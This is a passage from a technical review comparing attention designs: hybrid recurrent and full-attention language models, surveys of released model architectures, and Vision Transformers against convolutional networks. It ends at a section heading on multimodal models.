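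The pretrained hybrid led on three of these six tests but trailed on general questions and both coding tests. It caught up on those during mid-training, but the comparison was less closely matched at that stage because Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size, used the data mixture from a larger Olmo model, and merged the results of two runs.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about full attention than it first appears, because the replaced layers used sliding-window attention, which looks back only 4,096 tokens. It shows that a recurrent summary of the whole text can be more useful than an exact record of its latest part. The summary also takes less memory, about 1 megabyte per layer against 16 for the window.

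On RULER, Olmo 3 scored higher than the hybrid at 4,000 tokens (95.8 to 92.8), but the hybrid scored higher at 64,000 (76.9 to 70.9). In the 64,000-token comparison, both models used the same method of adapting to long texts. Merrill and colleagues emphasize a larger gain of 14.1 points at that length, but their released hybrid used a newer method than Olmo 3 did.

### Converting a trained Transformer

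Training two large models from scratch is expensive, so several teams have converted existing Transformers into hybrids. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, at Amazon, did this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. They first replaced each attention layer in turn with one that attended only to the latest 2,048 tokens, and measured how much performance on long texts fell. They then converted the half of the layers whose replacement had reduced performance least. Each new recurrent layer started with the query, key and value weights of the attention layer it replaced. They trained the hybrid first to imitate the original model, then to predict text by itself. Converting the 8-billion-parameter model took less than 150 billion training tokens, compared with 36 trillion for training the original.

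On texts of 128,000 tokens, hybrids with attention in the chosen layers reached 82 per cent of the Transformer's score, while hybrids with evenly spaced attention layers reached 52 per cent.

The next table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, tool use and instruction following. The "retrained Transformer" is the original model given the same final training as the hybrids.

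| Model | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | 55.3 | 59.2 |
| Retrained Transformer | 57.4 | 64.1 |
| Hybrid with Gated KalmaNet | 56.8 | 63.0 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 55.1 | Not tested |

The larger hybrid beat the original by 3.8 points, but the retrained Transformer beat the original by 4.9. The gain therefore came from the training, and the change of architecture lowered the score by about one point. The standard error is around half a point, so the drop is small but probably real.

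Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a hybrid with sliding windows in place of the recurrent layers. Every recurrent hybrid beat it by at least 5.5 per cent on long texts, although the windows took two to four times as much memory as the recurrent states. Mamba-2 scored 47.0 on these texts, Gated DeltaNet 48.4 and Gated KalmaNet 48.6. This order matches how precisely each layer can edit its state, though the last two are nearly tied.

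Smaller models gave less consistent results. In *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) converted three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained gates on all layers together to decide which should keep full attention. On three tests of recall from a given text, the smaller Transformer averaged 68.9 and its best hybrid 62.1, while the larger Transformer averaged 67.9 and its best hybrid 70.2. Only the hybrids had received extra training on long texts, so the larger hybrid's higher score doesn't show that recurrence improves recall. Common-sense scores barely changed at either size.

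In a November 2026 follow-up, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues let the model's weights adapt while the program tried out different combinations of layers, which raised RULER scores by a further 2.4 points on average. Results from early conversions may therefore understate what a hybrid can do.

### Which layers do the remembering

Borobia and colleagues tested what different layers contribute by switching them off in two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. In the Qwen model, switching off the 18 recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) layers multiplied perplexity by about 35,000, while switching off the six attention layers multiplied it by 82. This is weak evidence that the recurrent layers matter more, because there are three times as many of them, and removing 18 layers at random did even more damage.

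The Falcon test is more informative because every block has a Mamba-2 path and an attention path side by side. Switching off the Mamba-2 paths multiplied perplexity by 53, compared with 3.2 for the attention paths, but accuracy on exam questions fell to around the guessing rate in both cases. The models seem to rely mainly on recurrence to predict ordinary text, but need both paths for harder tasks. The researchers did not retrain the models after switching off either path, so a model trained without that path from the start might do much better.

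As a control, Borobia and colleagues also removed six random layers from a pure Transformer of similar size. In relative terms, its perplexity rose about 119 times as much as the hybrid's. That figure is unstable because only some of the random draws for the hybrid included its critical first layer.

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues found the two kinds of layer working more closely together in their test with the eight-entry dictionary. In the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the attention layer that did the lookup normally put 83 per cent of its attention weight on the right entry, but only 6 per cent without the three recurrent layers before it.

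To test whether the missing layers affected the query or the dictionary's keys, Zeng and colleagues combined the keys from an intact run with the query from a damaged one. The attention layer then picked the right entry only about half the time. With the query from the intact run and the keys from the damaged one, it picked correctly every time. So the recurrent layers build the query and the attention layer performs the lookup.

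The same division of work appeared in IBM's Granite models, which use Mamba-2. Removing the query-building layers from a Granite model reduced its accuracy to zero. Replacing them with Qwen's layers, connected by linear maps, restored it to 94 per cent, although the two companies had trained their models separately. The task was very simple, and larger models spread the work over several groups of layers, but the result still weakens the idea that recurrent layers in a hybrid only summarize the past using little computation. Switching off a whole kind of layer is therefore a crude test, because a lookup can fail when the attention layer is missing or when it receives a bad query.

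### The case for each side

On long inputs, hybrids are faster than full-attention models and use less memory. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi Linear generated tokens up to 6.3 times as fast as full attention with a million tokens of context, and ran about four times as fast on RULER at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens the speeds were similar. Lan and colleagues found that a hybrid showed no clear speed gain over a Transformer in reading short texts, but was 2.2 times as fast at 128,000 tokens and 2.8 times as fast at 256,000. At 512,000 the Transformer ran out of memory on a single GPU, while the hybrid still worked.

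The gains shrink when other parts of the network take most of the time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' hybrids generated text 1.8 to 2.3 times as fast as the Transformer at 8 billion parameters, but only 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast at 32 billion, because the feed-forward layers had grown while the stored keys and values per layer had not. They also note that faster generation speeds up reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce its own attempts at a problem. On a mathematics competition, their larger hybrid reached correct answers up to 1.6 times as fast as the Transformer.

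Full attention offers reliable retrieval and mature software. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had to write new GPU code and devise a new method for splitting long texts across processors. One of their hybrids, which combined recurrence and a sliding window in each layer, almost exactly matched the Transformer on short tasks. But the software ran the recurrence and the window one after the other, so at 16,000 tokens the hybrid generated text at 88 per cent of the Transformer's speed. Better code might make up the difference.

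### Why MiniMax went back

The Chinese company MiniMax had already dealt with many of those difficulties when it gave up linear attention. Its earlier model, MiniMax-01, used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention with fixed decay rates. In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which has 230 billion parameters and uses full attention in every layer. Explaining the decision, MiniMax (2025) concluded that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it definitely beats full attention in a commercial system. Sun, who led the model's pretraining, gives the same account in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

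One reason MiniMax kept full attention was complexity. A company has to support many uses at once, and MiniMax said the whole stack had become "monstrously complex". Another reason was a gap between benchmarks and reality, which the MiniMax team discussed in an analysis published by LMSYS (2025). Linear attention had seemed fine on ordinary prompts, but it was less accurate in reasoning and in conversations with many turns. The shortcuts MiniMax tested badly damaged the model's ability to connect separate clues, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes how MiniMax also tried a hybrid with sliding windows but did not adopt it.

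MiniMax's account deserves weight because the company had a strong incentive to keep a design that needed less compute and that it already knew how to build. A short benchmark could also miss the failures MiniMax describes. But the case against newer hybrids is weaker, because fixed fading is a simpler rule than Gated DeltaNet's and sliding windows did worse than recurrence in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests. Moonshot published favourable results for one such hybrid, Kimi Linear, in the same month.

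tscholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, a researcher whose team builds hybrids, objected to the popular conclusion that MiniMax had declared efficient attention dead. MiniMax itself had written that it was still working on the problem. For its later M3 model it chose sparse attention, in which each query consults only some of the earlier tokens. Sparse attention keeps a separate record of those tokens, as Tan and colleagues explain, so this was not a return to a fixed-size state.

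### Size and years of tuning

Even when two models are trained under matched conditions, one design may have had years more work behind it. Merrill and colleagues reused most of the settings from Olmo 3, which had suited a Transformer, and the hybrid might do better with its own. Conversions have a similar bias, because a hybrid that starts from a Transformer's weights inherits the way the Transformer learned to divide work among its parts. Moonshot's comparison may instead favour the layer that Moonshot invented.

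The tested models are also much smaller than the largest commercial ones. The largest converted model had 32 billion parameters, and Kimi Linear used about 3 billion for each token. A retrieval weakness could grow with scale, as MiniMax's experience suggests, or extra attention layers could eliminate it. A direct test would require training a full-attention counterpart to a very large hybrid, which would cost roughly as much as the hybrid itself.

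Moonshot has since used the hybrid design in a far larger model, but without a matching full-attention model for comparison. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and finished just behind the best proprietary models on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. This shows that a hybrid can be competitive at that scale, though a full-attention model with the same data and budget might have done better. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention among the model's 93 layers. In the next version, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept those 69 and replaced full attention with sparse attention in the other 24.

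## What released language models use

Few developers publish matched comparisons for their largest models, but many publish the finished designs, so it is possible to count how often each design appears. The counts don't show how the rejected designs would have performed.

### Fifty-nine releases

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, listed 59 releases from 14 model families, the latest from September 2026. They relied mainly on official papers, model cards and configuration files. Models released together with the same attention design share one entry, while later versions get their own, even if the design barely changed. For models that also handle images, they classified only the language part. They could not classify Kimi k1.5 because its developer disclosed too little, which leaves 58 releases.

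They call a model a hybrid if different parts of it use information from earlier tokens in different ways. Many of these hybrids have no recurrent layers. Google's Gemma 3, for example, counts as a hybrid because it has five layers that attend only to nearby tokens for every layer that attends to the whole text. The last two columns of the table come from the individual entries in the list.

| Period | Releases | Hybrids | With recurrent layers | Full attention in every layer |
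|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 17 | 9 | 5 |

Between the last two periods, hybrids rose from 36 to 63 per cent of releases, but models with recurrent layers rose only from 24 to 33 per cent. The other new hybrids combine different kinds of attention. Full attention shows a clearer trend, falling from about half of all releases to fewer than a fifth.

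The figures for recurrence also depend heavily on one developer, Qwen, which accounts for seven of the 15 models with recurrent layers. Without Qwen, their share would have fallen from 5 of 22 releases to 3 of 21. But the list leaves out some recurrent hybrids from 2026, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Upstage's Solar Open 2. Tan and colleagues say they chose the sample by judgement and did not weight it by how many people use each model.

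Some of the list's dates are also too late. It puts MiniMax M2 in May 2026, although MiniMax released it in October 2025. It puts Gemma 4 in July and DeepSeek V4 in June, but *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists both as being in an online gallery of model designs by April. Moving M2 to 2025 changes the hybrid counts only slightly, to 9 of 26 and 17 of 26.

In Raschka's gallery, *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 138 models into overlapping categories. Of these, 32 (23 per cent) have recurrent layers, close to the 26 per cent in the Alibaba list. Many models appear in both lists, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts would provide. In the gallery, 46 models mix local attention with attention over the whole text, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention.

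### The strongest open models

Tan and colleagues also examined 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They chose them from the high scorers on a general capability index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 22 September 2026. The models fall into three groups:

| Design | Models |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | K2-Horizon |
| Attention in every layer, with most or all layers using a restricted or compressed form | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
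| Recurrent layers combined with attention | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |

All 11 can still look up individual earlier tokens, the ability that recurrent networks lack in the proofs and tests on retrieval.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, has the simplest of the restricted designs. Sixty of its 70 layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and the other ten can attend to the whole text. For the last token of a 100,000-token text, full attention in all 70 layers would take about 7 million comparisons with earlier tokens, counting one attention head per layer. MiMo makes about 1 million, nearly all in the ten layers that can attend to the whole text.

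GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek developed. A small component, the indexer, gives the earlier tokens a quick, rough score, and ordinary attention is then applied only to those with the highest scores. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro's sparse layers use the same method with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which is about 2 per cent of a 100,000-token text. The other tokens stay in memory, and the indexer can choose them at the next step. The method's weakness is that attention can't use a relevant token if the indexer fails to select it.

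Running the indexer also takes time, so in GLM-5.2, the previous version, each group of four sparse layers shares one indexer. According to the developer's page, *GLM 5*, this reduces the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the context is a million tokens long.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses attention designs from two competitors. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* lists 34 layers of Moonshot's recurrent Kimi Delta Attention and 11 layers of DeepSeek's sparse attention, so no layer uses full attention. Z.ai released the model in the same month as the larger GLM-5.3, which has no recurrent layers. The company may have wanted to try recurrence in a smaller model before relying on it in its best one, though it could have had other reasons.

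### What the designs save

Memory use explains much of the move away from full attention. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* estimates how much memory each model needs to store the keys and values of one token. Nanbeige 4.3, a model from October 2026 with 33 billion parameters and full attention in all 52 layers, needs 208 kibibytes (KiB). A text of 500,000 tokens would take about 107 gigabytes. Kimi K3 has 85 times as many parameters but needs only 27 KiB per token, or about 14 gigabytes for the same text.

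Recurrence provides only part of that saving. Kimi K3's attention layers also compress their keys and values, so each stores about 1.1 KiB per token instead of the 4 KiB in Nanbeige's. If all 93 layers used this compressed attention, K3 would need about 105 KiB per token. Using recurrent layers for 69 of them reduces that to 27 KiB.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash saves this much memory without any recurrent layers. The part of its memory that grows with the text takes only about 3 KiB per token, because the model compresses what it stores and shares it across several layers. A developer who wants to process long contexts efficiently can therefore keep attention in every layer, provided that the compression and the selection of tokens work well enough.

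### Families that changed course

MiniMax has changed the type of attention in its models twice. Its models of January and June 2025 had seven layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. M2 used full attention throughout. In 2026 MiniMax-M3 used sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, and a successor in October used it in all 60. Full attention was evidently a safe choice while MiniMax worked on a method that needed less computation. The company has not returned to linear attention.

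Qwen and DeepSeek have both moved away from full attention, but in different ways. Qwen used full attention through Qwen3, released in spring 2025. That September, Qwen3-Next replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, and every later Qwen release on the list has the same ratio. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also replaced the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention. DeepSeek went from full attention with compressed keys and values to sparse attention in late 2025, and then to designs that compress the stored tokens further. None of its models on the list use recurrent layers.

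Qwen has kept its hybrid design through several generations, which is stronger evidence for recurrence than the release of any one hybrid. Moonshot also kept its recurrent layers when it revised Kimi K3. But DeepSeek has stayed competitive without recurrence, so these choices don't show that long contexts require it.

Releases since the September cut-off have continued in the same direction. Raschka's gallery includes 25 models dated between 23 September and 23 November 2026. Six have recurrent layers, two use full attention throughout, and the other 17 use sparse attention, local windows or other mixtures. One of the six, Fireworks' Ember-1, is a further-trained copy of Kimi K3, so it is weak evidence of what developers choose when they design a new model.

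Some developers that already use recurrence are using more of it. Ant Group's Ling 3.0 Flash, released in August, has five recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Ling 3.1 Flash, released in October, has seven. Other companies have avoided recurrence. Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open instead combines 46 local attention layers with 16 global ones.

### Why a design can spread without being the best

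Scores on capability tests can't show which attention design is best, because the models differ in many other ways. The 11 strong open models range from 27 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Tan and colleagues note that scores also depend on training data, later training, the amount of reasoning allowed and the software that runs the model, so they don't claim that any kind of attention makes a model better. Raschka also finds it notoriously difficult to tell which ingredients explain a model's performance.

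The available software can determine which designs get a fair trial. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, points out that a team can test a new kind of attention that runs 10 per cent slower than its current one, but probably not one that runs ten times slower. The team therefore has to partly optimise the code for a new design before it can tell whether the design is worth exploring. Tools such as FlexAttention, which generates fast code for a class of attention variants, reduce this work. They may also encourage teams to try those variants more often than designs outside the class.

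The lists also miss the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models. The Alibaba list includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and only the open Gemma models from Google. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

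Developers of closed models might have different priorities. They run their models on their own computers and could pay for full attention if it made the models better. But they also serve huge numbers of users, which gives them a strong reason to save memory. They don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell which reason has mattered more.

### Is a hybrid still a Transformer?

Many of the new models no longer use full attention in every layer, unlike the original Transformer's decoder. Kimi K3 also has no position vectors or other explicit marker of word order. But it still alternates layers that move information between tokens with layers that process each token separately, and it passes information between layers through residual connections.

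Whether Transformers still dominate depends on which of these features a model must have to count as a Transformer. The table applies three definitions to the models Tan and colleagues examined.

| What counts as a Transformer | The 11 strong open models | Listed releases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 1 | 5 of 27 |
| Some form of attention in every layer, without recurrent layers | 6 | 18 of 27 |
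| Some attention layers | 11 | 27 of 27 |

Forecasters have had to choose between such definitions to settle bets. One example is *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, a question on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money. Under its loose test, a model counts as a Transformer if it is "still recognizable as a transformer with modifications". To fail, a model would have to differ from the Transformer at least as much as the Transformer differs from a recurrent network. Most hybrids probably pass.

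Manifold's question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* uses criteria intended to be more exact. For a model to qualify, attention must account for more than half of the movement of information between tokens, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. Linear attention counts as attention, but state space models such as Mamba do not.

A definition of the Transformer that includes linear attention but excludes models that rely mainly on recurrence is hard to defend, because linear attention is itself recurrent. Qwen3.8 would probably count as a Transformer because its Gated DeltaNet layers are a form of linear attention, but it could also be excluded because they are recurrent. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning probably would not count, since it has 23 Mamba-2 layers and only six attention layers, yet Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are both versions of the same recurrence.

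The most useful distinction is between layers that keep a separate record of earlier tokens and layers that blend them into a fixed-size state, because the two have different strengths. Nearly all released language models still use attention, but they can now combine it with layers of the second kind, and attention rarely covers every earlier token in every layer. For decision-making, the loosest definition, which counts any network with an attention layer as a Transformer, would make convergence on the Transformer almost automatic. A robot controller with 20 recurrent layers and one attention layer would count, even if it owed most of its success to recurrence.

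Rush's bet with Frankle has the same ambiguity, because it refers only to a "Transformer-like model", according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*. In the 2022 CS224U podcast, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise, would count if it consisted mostly of Transformer blocks, and planned to ask Frankle. Frankle is almost certain to win if "Transformer-like" is read loosely. Under a strict reading, settling the bet would require knowing how the best closed models work, which their developers have not disclosed.

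## Images and mixed data: Transformers against convolutional networks

In vision, the Transformer competed with the convolutional network, which has two assumptions about images built into it, that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern can be recognized the same way wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer has to learn both from examples, so it needs more data. Researchers still disagree about how much of its later lead came from attention and how much from being compared with outdated convolutional networks.

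### Turning an image into tokens

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If each were a token, full attention would make about 2.5 billion comparisons in each layer, which is far too much computation. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, instead cut the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and used each patch as a token. This gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens and about 38,000 comparisons per layer.

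Each patch is a list of 768 numbers, because each of its 256 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The same learned matrix turns each patch's list into a token vector. The model adds a learned position vector, puts one extra token at the front, and passes the sequence through an ordinary Transformer encoder. A small head predicts the image's category from the extra token's final vector.

Convolutional networks assume locality, meaning that each output of a layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of the layer's input. They also assume that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, which is often called shift invariance.

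The Vision Transformer's attention layers don't assume that nearby pixels are related or that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Even in the first layer, a patch in one corner can attend to a patch in the opposite corner. If a cat moves 16 pixels to the right, which is one patch width, the patches that show it contain the same pixels as before but have different position vectors, and the model must learn that the difference doesn't matter. If the cat moves five pixels, the contents of the patches change too.

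With enough data, the model learns some of this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches ended up with similar position vectors, and that some attention heads in the lowest layers attended only to nearby patches while others attended to most of the image.

### The 2020 study

Dosovitskiy and colleagues built Vision Transformers with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. They pretrained them on ImageNet (1.3 million images), on a larger version of it (14 million), or on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images. Trained on ImageNet without strong measures against memorisation, the Transformers scored a few points below ResNets of similar size. The 307-million-parameter model also did worse than the 86-million one when pretrained on ImageNet. The larger models showed their full benefit only when pretrained on JFT-300M.

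One of the smaller Vision Transformers did much worse than a ResNet requiring similar computation when both were trained on a random subset of 9 million images from JFT-300M, but better on subsets of 90 million or more. A larger Vision Transformer and ResNet showed the same pattern.

The best Vision Transformer classified 88.55 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 87.54 per cent for the best ResNet pretrained on the same data. A smaller Vision Transformer reached 87.76 per cent with about a fifteenth of that ResNet's pretraining chip time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that training schedules and other settings could affect such figures, so they ran a more controlled study of 18 models on JFT-300M. In that study, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids that fed a convolutional network's output into a Transformer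 did slightly better than pure Transformers when pretraining used little computation, but the difference disappeared in larger models.

### Modernising the ResNet

The ResNets in that study were updated versions of a 2015 design. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, modernised a ResNet one step at a time without adding attention. Their target was the Swin Transformer, which limits attention to small windows of the image and had become a popular backbone for finding and outlining objects. These tasks need large images, where attention over the whole picture takes much more computation. Doubling the height and width gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons between them.

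| Version of the network | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1 |
| Trained with the methods used for vision Transformers | 78.8 |
| Computation redistributed between stages | 79.4 |
| Image cut into 4 × 4 patches at the start | 79.5 |
| Separate convolution for each entry of the vectors, and a wider network | 80.5 |
| Layers that widen in the middle, like a Transformer's feed-forward layer | 80.6 |
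| Convolution moved earlier in each block, and its grid enlarged from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 | 80.6 |
| Fewer nonlinear functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of the Transformer's type | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image (ConvNeXt-T) | 82.0 |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3 |

Better training alone closed about half the accuracy gap between the original ResNet and Swin-T. The finished network, ConvNeXt, matched or beat Swin at every size tested, and the largest version reached 87.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on 14 million images. Liu and colleagues adapted its design choices from vision Transformers, so Transformer research deserves some of the credit for ConvNeXt, although the network doesn't use attention.

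The plain Vision Transformer could also be improved. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) updated it in *ViT-5* with parts from recent language models. The next table combines their figures with those of Liu and colleagues, for models with 87 to 89 million parameters trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | Type | Billion operations per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B (2021) | Plain Vision Transformer | 17.6 | 81.8 |
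| Swin-B (2021) | Transformer with local windows | 15.4 | 83.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B (2022) | Convolutional | 15.4 | 83.8 |
| DeiT-III-B (2022) | Plain Vision Transformer | 17.6 | 83.8 |
| ViT-5-B (2026) | Plain Vision Transformer | 17.9 | 84.2 |

DeiT-III is almost the same network as DeiT, but better training raised its accuracy by two points, to the same level as ConvNeXt's. ViT-5's 0.4-point lead is over the original 2022 ConvNeXt, not the improved 2023 version.

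### Four billion images

ConvNeXt left open whether convolutional networks could match Vision Transformers at the largest scale, where Vision Transformers were supposed to be strongest. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that many papers had compared Vision Transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet. They pretrained NFNets, a purely convolutional family from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images. The loss fell as a power law of training computation, as it does in language models. The table compares their largest network with Vision Transformers from other Google teams, using the training time each would need on two generations of Google's chips.

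| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Core-hours on TPU-v4 | Core-hours on TPU-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3 | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2 | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3 | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45 | 280,000 | More than 500,000 |

Preparing the images differently during the final training raised the NFNet's score to 90.4 per cent. The convolutional network needed slightly less computing time than its closest rivals on the newer chip, for which its designers had optimised it, and slightly more on the older one. (The paper prints "250" for the older chip, evidently meaning thousands.) The comparison is inexact because the Transformers trained on about 3 billion images and their scores come from earlier papers. But these figures don't suggest a twofold advantage for attention.

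The result therefore depended on the baseline. The Vision Transformer needed a quarter to half the computation of a ResNet, but was roughly level with an NFNet. The 2020 comparison helped people choose between the new design and the network they already had, but it could not show that attention is better than convolution, because the two kinds of network also differed in many other ways.

### Neither attention nor convolution

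MLP-Mixer, which Tolstikhin and colleagues at Google introduced in 2021, uses neither convolution nor attention. It cuts the image into 196 patches, then alternates two small perceptrons. One processes each patch separately, like a Transformer's feed-forward layer. The other combines information across patches. It takes the same entry from every patch's vector and passes that list through learned weights, using the same weights for every entry. These weights are fixed after training, whereas attention computes new ones for every image.

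After pretraining on JFT-300M, Mixer came within a percentage point of the largest Vision Transformer on ImageNet. Smith and colleagues cite this result to support their view that computation and data matter most for any sensibly designed model. Mixer scaled much worse on language in Tay and colleagues' tests. This may be because images sit on a fixed grid, which suits fixed mixing weights, while related words can be any distance apart.

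### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Convolution has often done better on small or specialised datasets. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) reports that, when trained from scratch on embryo images, ConvNeXts with 9 to 89 million parameters reached 88.3 to 89.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.8 per cent for a Vision Transformer with 87 million. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tested the same object detector with a convolutional backbone of 95 million parameters and with a Vision Transformer of 97 million. The convolutional version was 11 points ahead on one set of aerial images, but the gap was narrower on a larger set, much as one would expect from the 2020 crossover.

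Pretraining shrinks the gaps between Transformers and convolutional networks. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a Vision Transformer with 6.7 billion parameters and a family of smaller Vision Transformers and ConvNeXts trained to imitate it. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares two of these smaller models, of nearly equal size, on seven sets of chest X-rays. At the higher resolution, the ConvNeXt led by at most one point and trailed slightly on one set. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) reports a score of 0.852 for a ConvNeXt from the family on a test of spotting changes between satellite images, against 0.833 for a Vision Transformer with four times as many parameters. These ConvNeXts were trained to imitate a Transformer, so the results don't show how well they would have done without it.

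Pretraining can matter more than either architecture or size. In *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), where the task was to label every pixel of outdoor scenes, Vision Transformers of the same size differed by 4.7 points depending only on how they had been pretrained. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues tested 1,038 vision models on recognising objects from fragments of their outlines. Performance correlated with the number of training images (0.81), and architecture mattered relatively little once they accounted for data and computation. This was a single unusual task, but the result agrees with that of Smith and colleagues.

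### Image generation

Diffusion models make a picture by gradually removing noise. Early ones did this with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. In 2023 William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net with a Transformer that worked on patches of a compressed image. Their diffusion Transformer beat earlier U-Net diffusion models at generating ImageNet pictures and kept improving as they gave it more computation.

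Improvements to the Vision Transformer can now carry over to image generators. Wang and colleagues put ViT-5 into SiT, a later diffusion Transformer, and its FID fell from 2.06 to 1.84 with nearly the same amount of computation. (FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.) Both versions were Transformers, so the result doesn't show whether attention beats convolution. A comparison with a U-Net modernised as thoroughly as ConvNeXt would be a fairer test.

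### Two ways to join images to text

Most vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, consist of parts trained separately. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A connector, often just a two-layer perceptron, converts each vector to the width used by the language model, which then processes the results as extra tokens.

The alternative is to train one network on all the tokens from the start. In the usual version, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls native multimodal pre-training, image patches and words enter the same decoder, and only the predictions of words count towards the loss. Some recent models fall between these two approaches. Moonshot trained Kimi K3's vision encoder from scratch together with its language part, while Google's Gemma 4 has no separate encoder.

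Released models differ in too many ways to show which design is better, so for *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained every version themselves. They counted all the computation each model used, including any for pretraining its encoder. The table gives average scores for models with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and equal total computation.

| Design | All visual questions | Reading text and charts in images | Text-only tests |
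|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with 0.4 billion parameters, trained with the backbone | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| No encoder | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| No encoder, backbone enlarged by 0.4 billion parameters | 38.8 | 25.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.4 billion image-only parameters in the backbone's first eight layers | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| 0.4 billion image-only parameters in the backbone's last eight layers | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |

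Models handled images better when some parameters were used only for images, and these parameters worked as well in the first layers of the language model as in a separate encoder. Spreading the same number of parameters across the whole backbone didn't help with images. Adding them to the first eight layers and using them for both text and images raised the score on visual questions, but only to 42.3 at best. Across backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, models without an encoder needed about three times as much computation to match those with one. Pretraining the encoder separately didn't help, even when Brown and colleagues ignored the computation it took.

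An earlier study by Shukor and colleagues (2025) found that models without an encoder did as well or slightly better. Brown and colleagues suggest that the encoder in that study may have learned too slowly because of its settings, and that the study's loss was an average in which text obscured the signal from images. The question is still open, though, because a model without an encoder caught up when a richer first layer compressed larger images, 640 pixels on a side, into the same number of tokens.

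According to Brown and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model as "encoder-free" but gave the later Inkling 2 Small a vision encoder with 292 million parameters.

### When images and text compete

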